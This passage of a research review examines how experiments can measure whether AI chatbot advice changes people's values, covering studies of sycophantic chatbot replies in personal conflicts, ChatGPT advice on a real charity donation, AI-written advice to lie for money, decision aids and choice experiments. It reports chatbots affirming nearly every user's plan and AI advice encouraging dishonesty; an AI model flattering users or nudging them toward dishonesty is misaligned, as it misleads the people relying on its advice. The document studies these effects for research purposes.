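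Following the advice brought no clear benefit. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but by the follow-up the groups did not differ. Those who followed the advice reported better well-being than those who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. Perhaps people who are ready to change something both follow advice and feel better, whatever the advice is about.

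### A different dilemma for every participant

When participants bring their own problems, an experiment can study decisions that matter to them. Unlike participants given the trolley problem, they know the other people involved, can correct a chatbot that misunderstands the situation, and have to live with the result. They can also describe the situation their own way, as they would in ordinary use.

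When participants bring their own problems, researchers have no common answer to score. Krügel and colleagues could count how many people approved of pushing the stranger, but counting how many of Luettgau's participants chose "yes" would not be useful, because one may have been deciding whether to leave a job and another whether to see a doctor about back pain. Researchers need a measure that fits every problem, and each one leaves something out. For example, the share of people who followed the advice doesn't show the direction of that advice. If half of the participants followed advice to put their families first and the other half followed advice to put themselves first, the share would be the same as if everyone had followed advice in one direction.

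Cheng and colleagues used only conflicts between the participant and someone who felt hurt, so "I should apologize" meant roughly the same thing for everybody, and shifts in their answers could be compared by direction. Participants in the live experiment had to recall a conflict "very similar" to one of four examples, which excluded 881 of the 1,713 people recruited. The researchers also chose fairly mild conflicts to avoid causing distress. These conflicts were in the past, so some participants may have apologized long before the experiment.

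Answers also vary more when people have different problems. Judging from the confidence intervals, the standard deviation for willingness to repair was about 1.9 points in the live experiment and 1.6 in the first imagined one, so the live experiment would need roughly 45% more people to detect a difference of the same size in points.

Conlon and Schwardmann used their measure on standard tasks, but it could also help with personal conflicts and decisions. For any decision, researchers can ask people which way they are leaning before the chat and record whether each person then moves toward or away from that leaning. Cheng's participants did not rate their own conduct before the live chat, so the experiment can't show who changed their minds.

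### From "I should apologize" to an apology

The three statements about repair are about what a person *should* do, which can differ from what they actually do. Someone can sincerely agree that she should apologize and never do it, because the conversation would be awkward or her friend isn't answering her calls. A man who leaves the chat sure that he was right may still apologize the next day because his brother apologized first, or because he misses him.

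In the experiments with imagined conflicts, people wrote a message to the other person, which was closer to real behavior than the other measures were. Of those who had read a critical AI reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault in the message, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. But nobody was going to receive the message, and the instructions had asked people to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so they were mostly restating their judgment of their own conduct.

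The gap between intention and action can be large. In the tamoxifen trial, the number of women who talked to a doctor was only about a fifth of the number who had expected to. Suppose that 60% of people intend to apologize after critical advice and 50% after sycophantic advice, and that a fifth of those who intend to apologize do so. Then 12% would apologize after critical advice and 10% after sycophantic advice. A trial would need about 3,800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and the live experiment had about 400 per group.

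Luettgau and colleagues found that people who said right after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had. This suggests that intentions have some predictive value, but each person gave both answers and may have remembered the first when giving the second. Luettgau and colleagues caution that people may misremember what they did or give the answer they think the researchers want.

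Researchers could get better evidence by asking the other person in the conflict, such as a friend or brother, a few weeks later whether the participant had apologised, with everyone's consent. But Cheng and colleagues told every participant at the end of the survey that the model's stance had been assigned for the experiment and wasn't a real judgment of their behaviour. Once people know that, their later acts no longer show what the advice alone would have done. Waiting until after the follow-up to tell them would avoid this but raise an ethical problem, because some people would spend weeks acting on a made-up verdict about a real relationship.

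## AI and human advice on a real donation

People can agree that they should apologize without having to do it, so their answers may be kinder than their conduct. An incentivized choice has real consequences, usually financial, for the participant or for someone else. Maier and colleagues, who had criticized Cheng's reliance on Reddit, used such a choice in November 2026 to compare AI advice with human advice.

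Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided beforehand how much of the prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets. After exclusions, 144 people had discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 in a live text chat, 150 had discussed it with a fellow participant, and about 130 had decided without advice. The AI and human advisors had similar, neutral instructions that explained the decision. The researchers promised not to deceive anyone about who the advisor was.

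The money was real, but few people can have expected to win it. If only one of these roughly 420 people won, each £10 pledged cost the giver about 2p on average. The lottery let the researchers ask about a sum large enough to matter, though some people may have been more generous because they would probably never receive the prize.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

People gave less after advice, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

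| | Average gift | Difference from no advice | 95% confidence interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice | £25.8 | −£4.6 | about −£10 to +£1 |
| Human advice | £28.3 | −£2.1 | about −£8 to +£4 |
| No advice | £30.4 | | |

The intervals in the last column are calculated from the paper's figures. For AI advice, Maier and colleagues report a *t* statistic of −1.59, which is the difference divided by its standard error. The standard error is therefore 4.6 ÷ 1.59, or about £2.9, and the interval extends about £5.7 on either side of −£4.6.

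The trial is compatible with AI advice having no effect or cutting gifts by a third, but it rules out a large increase. Maier and colleagues write in their title that neither kind of advice "changes incentivised behaviour", which is a stronger claim than these intervals support. If AI advice lowered gifts by £4.6, or 15%, a trial of this size would detect the effect only about one time in three.

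The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Comparing AI advice with no advice gave a Bayes factor of 2.4 in favour of no effect, which they call weak evidence. Their alternative hypothesis, a standard one, gives a 50% chance that the effect is larger than 0.7 standard deviations, or about £17 here. Few people would expect a four-minute chat to change the average gift by that much, and the evidence for no effect would be weaker still against an alternative that made small effects more likely.

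A few people also noticeably affected the averages. Two members of the AI group cut their gifts by £96 and £73 after the chat. If they had kept to their original plans, the group's average would have been about £1.20 higher, a quarter of the difference between that group and the one that received no advice.

The comparison between AI and human advice is more precise because people in both groups stated a non-binding plan before they chatted. These plans strongly predicted the final gifts, with a correlation of about 0.83, calculated from the published test. Adjusting for them removes most of the variation in generosity between people and reduces the margin of error from about £5.50 to £3. The two groups' gifts still did not differ detectably.

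People in the group without advice never stated a plan, so the researchers could not make the same adjustment for them. This group differed from the others in two ways, since its members neither wrote down a sum nor talked to anyone. Naming £20 may make people reluctant to change it, or make them think about how giving £20 would reflect on them. If naming a sum raised gifts and the AI's advice lowered them, the £4.6 difference would understate the effect of the advice.

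### An agreeable advisor and an unchanged average

Maier and colleagues had another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, classify the conversations. ChatGPT explicitly or implicitly affirmed what the person planned in 87% of its chats, compared with 47% for the human advisors. Outright challenges occurred in 0% of ChatGPT's chats and 3% of the human advisors' chats. The human advisors who didn't affirm a plan were therefore mostly neutral, and some said very little. None of these groups resembles the group in Cheng's experiment whose chatbot told people they had behaved unacceptably.

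If ChatGPT affirmed nearly everyone's plan, it could have influenced many people without changing the average donation. Suppose one person plans to give £10 and another £50. Without advice, both reconsider and give £20 and £40. An advisor that calls both plans reasonable might keep them at £10 and £50. The average would still be £30, even though the advice changed each donation by £10.

To detect this, researchers would need to know how far people move from their plans without an advisor, but the study has no record of plans in the group without advice. A wider spread of final gifts in the AI group would hint at it, but the published confidence intervals appear to assume the same standard deviation, about £24, in all three groups, so they can't show whether the spreads differed. Maier and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could compare the actual spreads and check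 whether people ended up closer to their plans after talking to ChatGPT than after talking to a person.

If an advisor entrenches people's plans, it should also make those people more confident. Confidence averaged about 83 in both advice groups and 79 in the group without advice, but chance could easily produce that difference, and stating a plan might also explain it. Conlon and Schwardmann's results are evidence against entrenchment, since their sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite leanings slightly closer together. That finding may not carry over to the donation, because their chatbot could offer useful information about investments and other tasks, whereas no fact settles how much of £97 a person ought to keep.

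### What the model gave when asked alone

Maier and colleagues also put the donation decision to ChatGPT directly, without a conversation. It gave the whole £97 to charity in 20 of 20 trials, whether the prompt made it a participant or an advisor.

In the actual chats, ChatGPT named a sum 64% of the time, and the sums averaged £36.7, although this test alone would have led one to expect it to push people towards giving everything. The human advisors named a sum 33% of the time, with an average of £35.9. If ChatGPT's advice had moved people just a tenth of the way from £30 to £97, the average gift would have risen by nearly £7, well outside the interval.

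The researchers attribute this to ChatGPT accommodating the person it was talking to. A direct question contains nothing about the person except that they have £97 to divide. In a chat, someone may say that she is behind on her rent, or that she was thinking of £20, and ChatGPT's replies build on what she has said. The human advisors named similar sums because they came from the same population as the people they advised.

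The instructions to both advisors included an example of a woman called Alice who gives £47, which might also have made the suggested sums more similar. This probably isn't the main reason, because ChatGPT gave away everything even when prompted as an advisor. Checking whether ChatGPT suggested larger sums to people who had planned larger gifts would help confirm accommodation.

This makes it harder to predict a chatbot's influence from its answers to a questionnaire or a set of dilemmas. Those answers may show what the model produces when nobody has expressed a preference, but people who ask for advice nearly always reveal one.

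The average suggested sum was also £8 to £11 higher than the average gift among people who got advice. The comparison is rough because many of them never received a suggested sum, but evidently not everyone who got advice adopted the advisor's figure.

### People as the comparison group

A group with human advisors shows whether AI advice has a different effect from talking to a person. If gifts had fallen by £10 after both AI and human chats, the likely cause would be something the chats had in common, such as discussing the decision or stating a plan.

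In Maier's trial, the human advisors had the same task as ChatGPT, which a fair comparison requires. They chatted live, read similar instructions and had no reason to prefer one answer. But ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per chat, while the human advisors wrote 65. ChatGPT was also more likely to give facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendation.

Participants rated ChatGPT as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, by more than 0.9 standard deviations on each measure, but gave no more after talking to it. Other evidence also suggests that more convincing AI is not always better at changing behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for real petitions. Across 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, those that increased support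 for a petition most were no better at getting people to sign it (correlation 0.05). Giving more information helped to change attitudes but not to get signatures.

Researchers could make the advisors more alike by limiting the AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports such a test with political arguments. The AI averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for elite competitive debaters, and it answered almost at once. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. A limit like this helps explain an advantage, but it makes the AI less like the AI people normally use. Maier and colleagues left ChatGPT unrestricted, so their trial compares typical AI advice with typical advice from a stranger.

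Only 64% of the people with human advisors believed that they were talking to a human, even after the promise of no deception. ChatGPT did not have this problem. People who doubted that their advisor was human may have treated the advice as AI advice, which would make the groups more alike. The donation results were the same when the researchers kept only people who believed their advisor was human, but that left fewer than 100 people in the group and a wider margin of error.

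A paid stranger is also a limited substitute for the people someone would normally ask for advice. A friend knows whether you can afford to give £50, and has a relationship with you that continues after the decision.

### Advice to lie for money

In an earlier experiment with real money, AI advice clearly changed what people did. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. Reporting a one was worth £0.50 and reporting a six was worth £3, but only a tenth of participants were paid. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports should average 3.5.

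Some people first read advice that encouraged them either to report honestly or to report a high number. The table gives the results for people who didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the advice.

| | Average report | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
| If everyone were honest | 3.50 | 17% |
| No advice | 3.98 | 21% |
| AI advice to be dishonest | 4.59 | 32% |
| Human advice to be dishonest | 4.58 | 39% |
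| AI advice to be honest | 4.00 | 22% |
| Human advice to be honest | 3.92 | 19% |

Advice to be dishonest raised the average report by 0.6, or about 0.4 standard deviations, whichever source it came from. Telling people the source made no detectable difference. An effect of 0.4 standard deviations on donations would be about £10, which is roughly the largest effect consistent with the results of Maier's trial.

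The AI and human advice matched closely partly because of how Leib and colleagues produced the texts. They paid people to write persuasive advice, trained an open-source model called GPT-J on it, and put both sets of texts through the same checks for length, clarity and grammar. Readers asked to guess the source were right half the time, no better than chance. This is a good test of whether people respond differently to AI advice as such, but it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a modern chatbot that writes its own arguments and answers objections.

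Advice to be honest had no detectable effect, although people without advice lied enough to leave room for improvement. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. Reports exceeded the honest average by 0.48, and the confidence interval for AI advice includes a drop of 0.28, more than half of that excess.

Leib and colleagues suggest that bad advice works better than good advice because it gives people who are tempted to lie an excuse. People who read the bad advice did rate lying as more justifiable and more common. Other people seem to accept the excuse to some degree. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), 633 people could pay to take money from someone who had kept a sum instead of sharing it with a charity. They spent 5.4 points on average when the person had received no advice, 4.3 when the advice had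 been selfish and 6.1 when the person had ignored advice to share. It made no difference whether the advice came from an AI or a human.

### Whether directive advice explains the difference

The dishonest advice told readers what to do and pushed them all in the same direction. Maier's advisors could recommend anything. If some encouraged people to donate more and others to donate less, the effects would largely cancel out in the average.

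Two studies of donations fit this explanation, because in both the AI was instructed to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for a cause increased donations to the organization behind that cause by 4.9% of participants' bonus money. In the final experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2,888 people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who had talked to a persuasive AI gave 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. When people received another £1 to divide about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

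As shares of Maier's £97 prize, increases of 4.9% and 21% would be about £5 and £21. The upper end of the interval for AI advice in his trial is about £1, so ChatGPT without an assigned goal did not raise gifts as much as these persuaders did. Facts alone are unlikely to explain the difference, since ChatGPT also told many people what their money could do. But the charities, models and sums differed too, and people may give away a share of £1 more readily than the same share of £97.

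Having an assigned side is not enough for advice to have an effect, because the advice to be honest had one too. Advice may need to point towards something people already partly want, such as extra money or the satisfaction of helping a child. It also may not need to be directive. *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (Babin and Chauhan, 2026) reports that both AI and human advice made people more cooperative or generous in three games played for money, and that human advice had a larger effect.

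Of the three games, only the dictator game closely resembles a donation. A player divides 100 tokens with someone who has no say, and advice raised the amount given by 8%. The increases were larger in the other two games, at 14% for cooperation in a "stag hunt" and 19% for contributions to a shared fund. In the stag hunt, cooperating benefits a player only if the other player cooperates too, so advice to cooperate may have led people to expect cooperation without making them care more about others. With the shared fund, a player always earns more by contributing nothing, because each token contributed returns only three quarters of a token to the giver. Even so, people may be more willing to contribute if they expect the other player to do the same.

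The AI advice in Babin and Chauhan's 2024 supplement to *Chatbot or Humanaut?* gave players little direction. For the dictator game, it listed considerations such as fairness, self-interest and altruism, and said there was no right or wrong answer. The human advice was more specific and appealed more to social norms. Its advantage may therefore come from being more definite, and a chatbot that advised players to "split it evenly" might have done as well.

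The design also makes the comparison between AI and human advice hard to interpret. Some players chose their source of advice, some paid for it and others were assigned one at random. People who ask for a human's opinion may be more cooperative to begin with, so only the random assignments allow a fair comparison. The stakes were low as well, with each token worth one cent.

Directive advice could plausibly explain much of the difference between Maier's result and the others, but no experiment has tested this on a single decision. Researchers could repeat the £97 lottery with one chatbot that argues for giving more, one that argues for keeping more and one with no assigned side. If the explanation is right, gifts should rise in the first group and fall in the second. If gifts stayed the same in all three, the difference would more likely come from the size of the prize or from how firmly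 people had already decided what to give.

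## Which outcome measures can detect a value shift

Suppose researchers did repeat the £97 lottery, and a chatbot that argued for giving more raised the average gift. They still wouldn't know what had changed. The donors might care more about strangers' lives than before, or they might have learned how much a mosquito net achieves. The chatbot might also have mentioned a high figure that stuck in their minds. A simple model of choice separates these possibilities:

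log odds of choosing an option = push + sum of (weight × believed consequence)

The weights are the person's values. The believed consequences are what she expects to happen if she chooses the option. The push is whatever the wording, order or default adds when her beliefs and weights stay the same. (In the statin trial, a higher intercept could reflect either a push or a change in belief.)

Suppose the job in the other city pays 20% more, and the woman believes her father's yearly risk of a serious fall will rise by 10 percentage points if she goes. Her weights are 0.5 for every 10% of extra pay and −1.0 for every 10 points of extra risk. With no push, the log odds of going are (0.5 × 2) + (−1.0 × 1) = 0, a 50% chance. The table shows the effects three different chatbot replies could have. All the numbers are made up.

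| What the reply does | Log odds of going | Chance of going |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her about home care, which halves the extra risk | 0 + (0.5 × 2) + (−1.0 × 0.5) = 0.5 | 62% |
| Persuades her to give her father's risk half as much weight | 0 + (0.5 × 2) + (−0.5 × 1) = 0.5 | 62% |
| Uses wording that favours going | 0.5 + (0.5 × 2) + (−1.0 × 1) = 0.5 | 62% |

Only the second reply causes a value shift, but a researcher who records whether she goes will get the same result from all three.

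### What decision-aid trials measure

Trials of decision aids usually measure what patients know and how they feel about their decision, and some also score whether the choice was "informed". Reder and Kolip (2017), in *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?*, used all of these measures. They wrote to 7,400 German women aged 50 who were due to receive their first invitation to breast screening, and analysed data from 913. The decision is preference-sensitive because screening can catch a cancer early but also leads to false alarms and unnecessary treatment. The control group received only the screening programme's standard brochure, while the other women also received an online decision aid with pictographs and an exercise in rating how much each fact mattered to them.

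A choice counted as informed if the woman answered at least four of seven questions about screening correctly and her choice matched her attitude. Reder and Kolip measured attitude by asking women to place screening between opposites such as "beneficial" and "harmful", which gave a score from −8 to 8. Planning to attend matched a score of zero or more, and planning not to attend matched a negative score. The calculation left out undecided women.

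| | Decision aid | Brochure only |
|---|---|---|
| Enough knowledge, just after the aid | 66.8% | 31.4% |
| Informed choice, just after the aid | 61.5% | 28.9% |
| Enough knowledge, three months later | 51.3% | 40.2% |
| Informed choice, three months later | 39.8% | 30.3% |
| Had attended the screening programme by then | 62.0% | 61.9% |

The aid doubled the share of informed choices at first, but nearly all of the increase came from greater knowledge. By a rough estimate, 92% of the women with enough knowledge in each group made choices that matched their attitudes. This estimate is the share of informed choices divided by the share of women with enough knowledge.

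Decisional conflict fell too. *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions* lists the five parts of the full scale as feeling uninformed, feeling unclear about one's values, uncertainty, feeling unsupported and ineffective decision making. Reder and Kolip used a short version with four yes-or-no questions. Just after using the aid, 92% of women said they were clear about which benefits and risks mattered most to them, compared with 77% of those who had not used it. This question records how clear a woman's priorities are, not what they are, and she could be equally clear about priorities she has held for years and ones she formed that morning. Reder and Kolip add that nobody knows whether high decisional conflict is bad, since it may be a sign of careful thought.

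Regret three months later was about 12 points out of 100 in both groups. By then the women who had used the aid had a slightly less favourable attitude to screening (2.8 against 3.4), although just as many had attended. Reder and Kolip suspect that the women had learned how small the personal benefit is, but the women may instead have come to care more about false alarms. An attitude score can't distinguish these explanations because it combines what people believe about screening with how much they care about each outcome.

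The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), pooled 209 trials with 107,698 participants. Decision aids raised knowledge by about 12 points out of 100. They lowered scores for feeling uninformed by 10 points and for feeling unclear about values by 8, and made no detectable difference to regret. People who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that matched their informed values (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13), but only 21 of the trials measured this. In the previous edition, Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017) noted that trials measure the match in various ways and that none is a gold standard.

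*Clarifying Values* reviewed exercises that help patients work out what they care about, and found that the exercises reduced mismatched choices by about 4 percentage points. The most successful exercises calculate how well each option fits the person's priorities, as Bansback's program does.

### Why concordance can miss a value shift

Suppose 100 women each face the same choice between staying for their father and leaving for a job. Before they talk to a chatbot, 60 say that duty matters more to them than their careers and plan to stay, while 40 say the opposite and plan to go. Every woman's choice matches her values, so concordance is 100%. The chatbot then persuades 30 of the 60 that their careers matter more, and they decide to go. Now 30 women plan to stay and 70 plan to go. Concordance is still 100% because the 30 women's values changed along with their choices.

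A trial by Korfage, Fuhrel-Forbis and colleagues (2013), *Informed choice about breast cancer prevention*, found a similar pattern. It tested an online aid about two preventive drugs, tamoxifen and raloxifene, with 585 women at high risk of breast cancer. Right afterwards, 75% of the women who had used the aid thought the drugs were a poor choice for them, compared with 62% of a control group, and 85% said they wouldn't take one, compared with 77%. But women's intentions matched their attitudes about equally often in both groups (p = 0.78). The aid probably changed attitudes by informing women, since 62% of its users knew enough about the drugs, compared with 7% of the control group. Intentions could have matched attitudes just as often if the aid had only frightened them.

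Concordance compares a person's choice with her attitude to the option. It is often high because that attitude is roughly the total on the right-hand side of the model, which also determines her choice. In one trial covered by *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making*, 94.2% of people who used an aid made choices consistent with their values, as did 92.7% of the comparison group.

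Researchers can avoid the problem by recording values before the advice, as Carling and colleagues did, and comparing later choices with those values. The 30 women would then show up as mismatches. But a woman who had thought hard and changed her priorities for good reasons would also show up as one, so a mismatch alone does not show that something went wrong.

### Recovering weights from repeated choices

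People often find it hard to say how much one thing matters to them compared with another. In a discrete choice experiment, researchers estimate this from the choices people make. They describe each option by a few features, change the features from one question to the next, and ask people to choose many times. They then calculate the weights for the features that best explain those choices.

Suppose researchers show a large group of women several job offers that differ in pay and in the extra risk to the father. Each woman starts with the weights in the earlier example. The table shows the share who would accept each offer before any advice, after advice that halves the weight she gives to the father's risk, and after wording that adds a push of 0.5.

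| Extra pay | Extra risk of a fall | Before advice | Weight on risk halved | Push of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 73% | 73% | 82% |
| 20% | 10 points | 50% | 62% | 62% |
| 20% | 30 points | 12% | 38% | 18% |
| 40% | 10 points | 73% | 82% | 82% |

The second and third offers differ only by 20 points of risk, so comparing them gives the weight on risk. Before the advice, 50% and 12% accept, or log odds of 0 and −2. Twenty points of risk lower the log odds by 2, so the weight is −1.0 per 10 points. In the next column, the shares are 62% and 38%, or log odds of 0.5 and −0.5, so the weight is −0.5. With the push, the log odds are 0.5 and −1.5. The gap is 2, as it was before the advice, so the weight is still −1.0.

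In the same way, the second and fourth offers show that the weight on pay is 0.5 per 10% throughout. Before the advice, the women wanted 20% more pay to accept 10 points of extra risk. After the advice that changed their weights, they wanted only 10% more. If the researchers had used only offers with 10 points of extra risk, the value shift and the push would have looked identical.

A change in belief is harder to rule out, because researchers can infer only the product of a weight and a believed consequence from people's choices. A chatbot might convince the women that doctors exaggerate the danger of falls. If they then treated a stated risk of 10 points as 5, their choices would look the same as if they gave falls half as much weight. Researchers therefore need to ask people how much they believed the descriptions.

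Meulman, Rotteveel and colleagues (2026), in *What Value Do Dutch Citizens Place on Health Interventions*, used the method on a moral trade-off. They gave 614 Dutch adults 12 pairs of health programmes and asked which of each pair public insurance should cover. The programmes differed in the healthy years of life they added, how the benefit was divided between richer and poorer people, their cost, and whether they prevented or cured disease. Every 10,000 healthy years had a weight of 0.221, and giving most of the benefit to poorer people instead of sharing it equally between income groups had a weight of −0.315. A programme favouring the poor therefore had to add about 14,300 more healthy years (0.315 ÷ 0.221 × 10,000) to be as attractive as one that shared the benefit equally.

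Nobody in that study received advice, but a trial could compare this figure between people who had and hadn't consulted a chatbot. Researchers would also have to look beyond the average, because a chatbot could make groups with different priorities more extreme and leave the average weights about the same. Meulman and colleagues found four such groups, including one (24%) that mainly wanted as much health as possible and another (27%) that strongly preferred equal shares. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* (Keßler and Krumpal, 2025) used a similar experiment for another moral choice, in which 1,998 people decided which patients should receive scarce treatment.

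### Inconsistent answers and unstable weights

Recovered weights also depend on how consistently people answer. If someone starts answering more carelessly, her choices move closer to 50–50 and all her weights shrink, as if she had come to care less about everything.

An experiment with heart failure patients shows that a single message can have this effect. *Guidance or Misdirection?* (Genie, Reed and Ozdemir, 2026) analysed a survey in which patients chose between two implanted devices and no device. In a practice question, both devices carried risks and had no benefits, yet 340 of the 626 patients picked one. The researchers showed a random half of these 340 patients a message pointing this out. In later questions, where devices could have real benefits, the predicted chance of choosing no device was 18% for patients who had seen the message and 10% for the other half. In the model this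 is a push, although the message may also have made some patients doubt that devices work. The choices of patients who had seen the message were also about 24% less consistent.

Trade-offs are safer to compare than single weights. In the job example, shrinking both weights by 24% turns 0.5 and −1.0 into 0.38 and −0.76. The ratio between them is unchanged, so the women would still want 20% more pay for 10 points of risk. But a researcher who looked only at the second weight would think the women cared less about their fathers.

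Weights also vary without any advice. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had people decide which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and some pairs were repeated. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, participants departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the patient, but 12% to 14% when opinions were divided. They changed their answers most when their own weights made the two patients nearly equal. Unfortunately, these pairs are also the most informative about a person's weights.

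Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and used it to predict the person's choice for every possible pair of patients. Predictions from two sessions with the same person differed on 17% of pairs. Some of that difference is unavoidable with so few choices, since predictions differed on 11% of pairs even when the models were fitted to the answers of an imaginary, perfectly consistent person. Predictions for two different people differed on 22%, not much more than for the same person twice. A change in one person's weights after a chat is therefore weak evidence that the chat changed that person's values. Averages over many people are more reliable, but they need a control group.

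Small samples also make value shifts harder to detect. *Is the Nintendo Wii Fit really acceptable to older people?* reports a choice experiment about therapy programmes that patients completed before and after an intervention. The weight on using the Wii Fit, an exercise game, went from −0.20 to −0.49, and only the second figure differed significantly from zero. This doesn't show that patients came to dislike the game. With 21 patients the first time and 18 the second, the confidence intervals overlap so much that the weight may not have changed at all.

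### Separating two moral inclinations

Lyu and colleagues used a related method, process dissociation, to study the effect of chatbots that argued from moral rules or from consequences. Rejecting a sacrifice can mean either that a person strongly opposes harming people or that she doesn't care much about the outcome. To separate these, Lyu and colleagues used ten dilemmas in which a harmful act leads to the best result, and ten in which a similar act does not. Two scores follow from the share of harmful acts a person rejects in each set:

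outcome score = share rejected when harm doesn't pay − share rejected when it does

rule score = share rejected when harm pays ÷ (1 − outcome score)

Someone who rejects 90% of harmful acts when the harm doesn't improve the overall outcome and 50% when it does has an outcome score of 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4, and a rule score of 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 0.83. In the experiment with a no-chatbot control group, the chatbot that argued from rules raised the rule score by 0.77 standard deviations and lowered the outcome score by 0.75. The chatbot that argued from consequences raised the outcome score by 0.67 and left the rule score about the same. A count of rejected sacrifices would have shown that the two chatbots had opposite effects, but not that the first changed both scores while the second changed only the outcome score.

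The scores came from the same 20 dilemmas that participants had discussed with the chatbot, so they may partly reflect new verdicts on those cases. Lyu and colleagues also acknowledge that people may reject a sacrifice because they doubt it would work. This doubt would be a belief rather than a value, but it would affect the scores in the same way.

### Weight of advice

When choices are numbers, researchers can measure how far people move toward what the advisor recommended. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI (2026)* gives the standard formula:

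weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advised − initial)

If someone plans to donate £20, hears a suggestion of £40 and gives £30, the weight of advice is 0.5, which is the £10 change in her gift divided by the £20 gap between her plan and the suggestion. It is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely. It is negative if she moves away from the advice and above 1 if she overshoots. The measure becomes unstable when the advice is close to the original plan. If she plans £39, hears £40 and gives £42, her score is 3, although she changed her gift by only £3. If the suggestion equals her plan, the formula divides by zero.

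Weight of advice has a serious drawback for studying agreeable chatbots. In the trial by Maier and colleagues, ChatGPT affirmed most donors' plans, so the measure would be undefined or nearly meaningless for many donors, even if the chat had influenced them.

The measure also records reliance on the advisor, not values. After hearing £40, one donor may go from £20 to £30 and another from £60 to £50. Both score 0.5, although one became more generous and the other less. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* shows that when someone combines her own forecast with the advice, the score depends on how precise she thinks each is. If she thinks they are equally precise, the score is 0.5. A high score can therefore mean only that she thinks the advisor knows more than she does, for example about what a charity achieves.

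### What each measure can miss

The table compares the main ways of measuring a shift. The last column lists studies that used each measure, though Meulman and colleagues did not study advice.

| Measure | Can detect | Can miss | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict ratings | A new judgment of the case | Whether beliefs, weights or a push caused it | Krügel and colleagues |
| Values questionnaire | A change in general priorities, even if the verdict stays the same | Whether the new priorities affect any choice | Rahman and colleagues |
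| Recovered weights | A change in how people trade one consideration against another | Considerations left out of the options, and disbelief in the stated facts | Meulman and colleagues |
| Real behaviour | Whether people act differently | The reason, and opposite changes that cancel out | Maier and colleagues |
| Self-reported influence | Whether people notice an influence and admit it | Any influence they don't notice | Ikeda |

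Real behaviour matters most to the people a choice affects, such as the father, but it is a poor guide to values because beliefs, weights and presentation all influence it. A questionnaire like the one Rahman and colleagues used comes closer to measuring the weights, but its portraits are general. The woman may give the same answers about helping others and still have decided that she owes her father less. Recovered weights can detect such a change if the researchers included the right features. An experiment about pay and falls would miss a change in how much she cares about her father's loneliness.

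Self-reports are the weakest evidence of a value shift, because people can adopt a new priority without remembering where it came from. They are still useful alongside another measure. If that measure shows a change in how people weigh moral considerations, but they say nothing influenced them, researchers have reason to look more closely at how the advisor caused the change.

### Distortion or considered change

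A perfect measure of weights would show that the woman's values had changed, but not whether the chatbot had misled her or helped her think. To find out, researchers could tell her which answer the chatbot was arguing for, show her the best case for the other side, wait a few days and then ask if she stands by her new priorities. Tversky and Kahneman's standard for framing effects also depends on what people would accept after reflection.

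A regret scale is a crude version of this question, and it barely distinguishes good decisions from bad ones. In the mammography trial, the women who used only the brochure were less likely to make an informed choice but felt no more regret than the other women.

The answer may also depend on how researchers ask. Genie and colleagues first tested their survey in interviews with six patients. Three chose a device with risks and no benefits, but when the interviewer asked about it, they said they had made a mistake and would switch. In the main survey, patients who made the same choice saw a message explaining the problem and could choose again, and 71% still chose a device. The three interviewed patients are a very small sample, and they may have switched because they felt the interviewer expected it. The survey patients may have skimmed the message or thought that any treatment was better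 than none. It is therefore hard to tell which response showed what patients really wanted.

A deeper objection is that the influence may itself produce the endorsement. If the chatbot has persuaded the woman to care less about filial duty, she will judge the change by standards that give duty less weight, so it will look to her like an improvement. The more thoroughly an advisor changes someone's values, the more she may approve of the result. If one chatbot makes people value duty more, another makes them value it less, and both groups say afterwards that they are glad, their approval can't show which group, if either, was misled.

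But if any outside influence made endorsement worthless, nobody's endorsement of their own values would count. The woman's sense of duty probably came from her parents, and she would judge it by standards they helped to form. It seems more sensible to ask how the change came about. It matters whether she knew that the chatbot was taking a side, whether she heard the other side, and whether she would accept what moved her as a reason.

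Researchers could ask a participant before the conversation what ought to change her mind. She might say that she would want to know if she was mistaking guilt for duty, but wouldn't want to be worn down by repeated appeals to her ambition. The chatbot can't have shaped that answer, but it may be too narrow, because someone who has never heard a good argument against her view can't say in advance that she would accept it.

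The endorsement question is therefore more informative when the woman rejects her new priorities than when she endorses them. If she rejects them once she knows how she came to hold them, that is good evidence of distortion, because she does so despite whatever influence remains. If she endorses them, they may be the result of careful thought, or the chatbot may have been very persuasive.

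## Which trial designs can detect a value shift

Even with a good measure of people's values, researchers need to know what those values would have been without the advice. The table shows how the main experiments on AI advice tried to find out.

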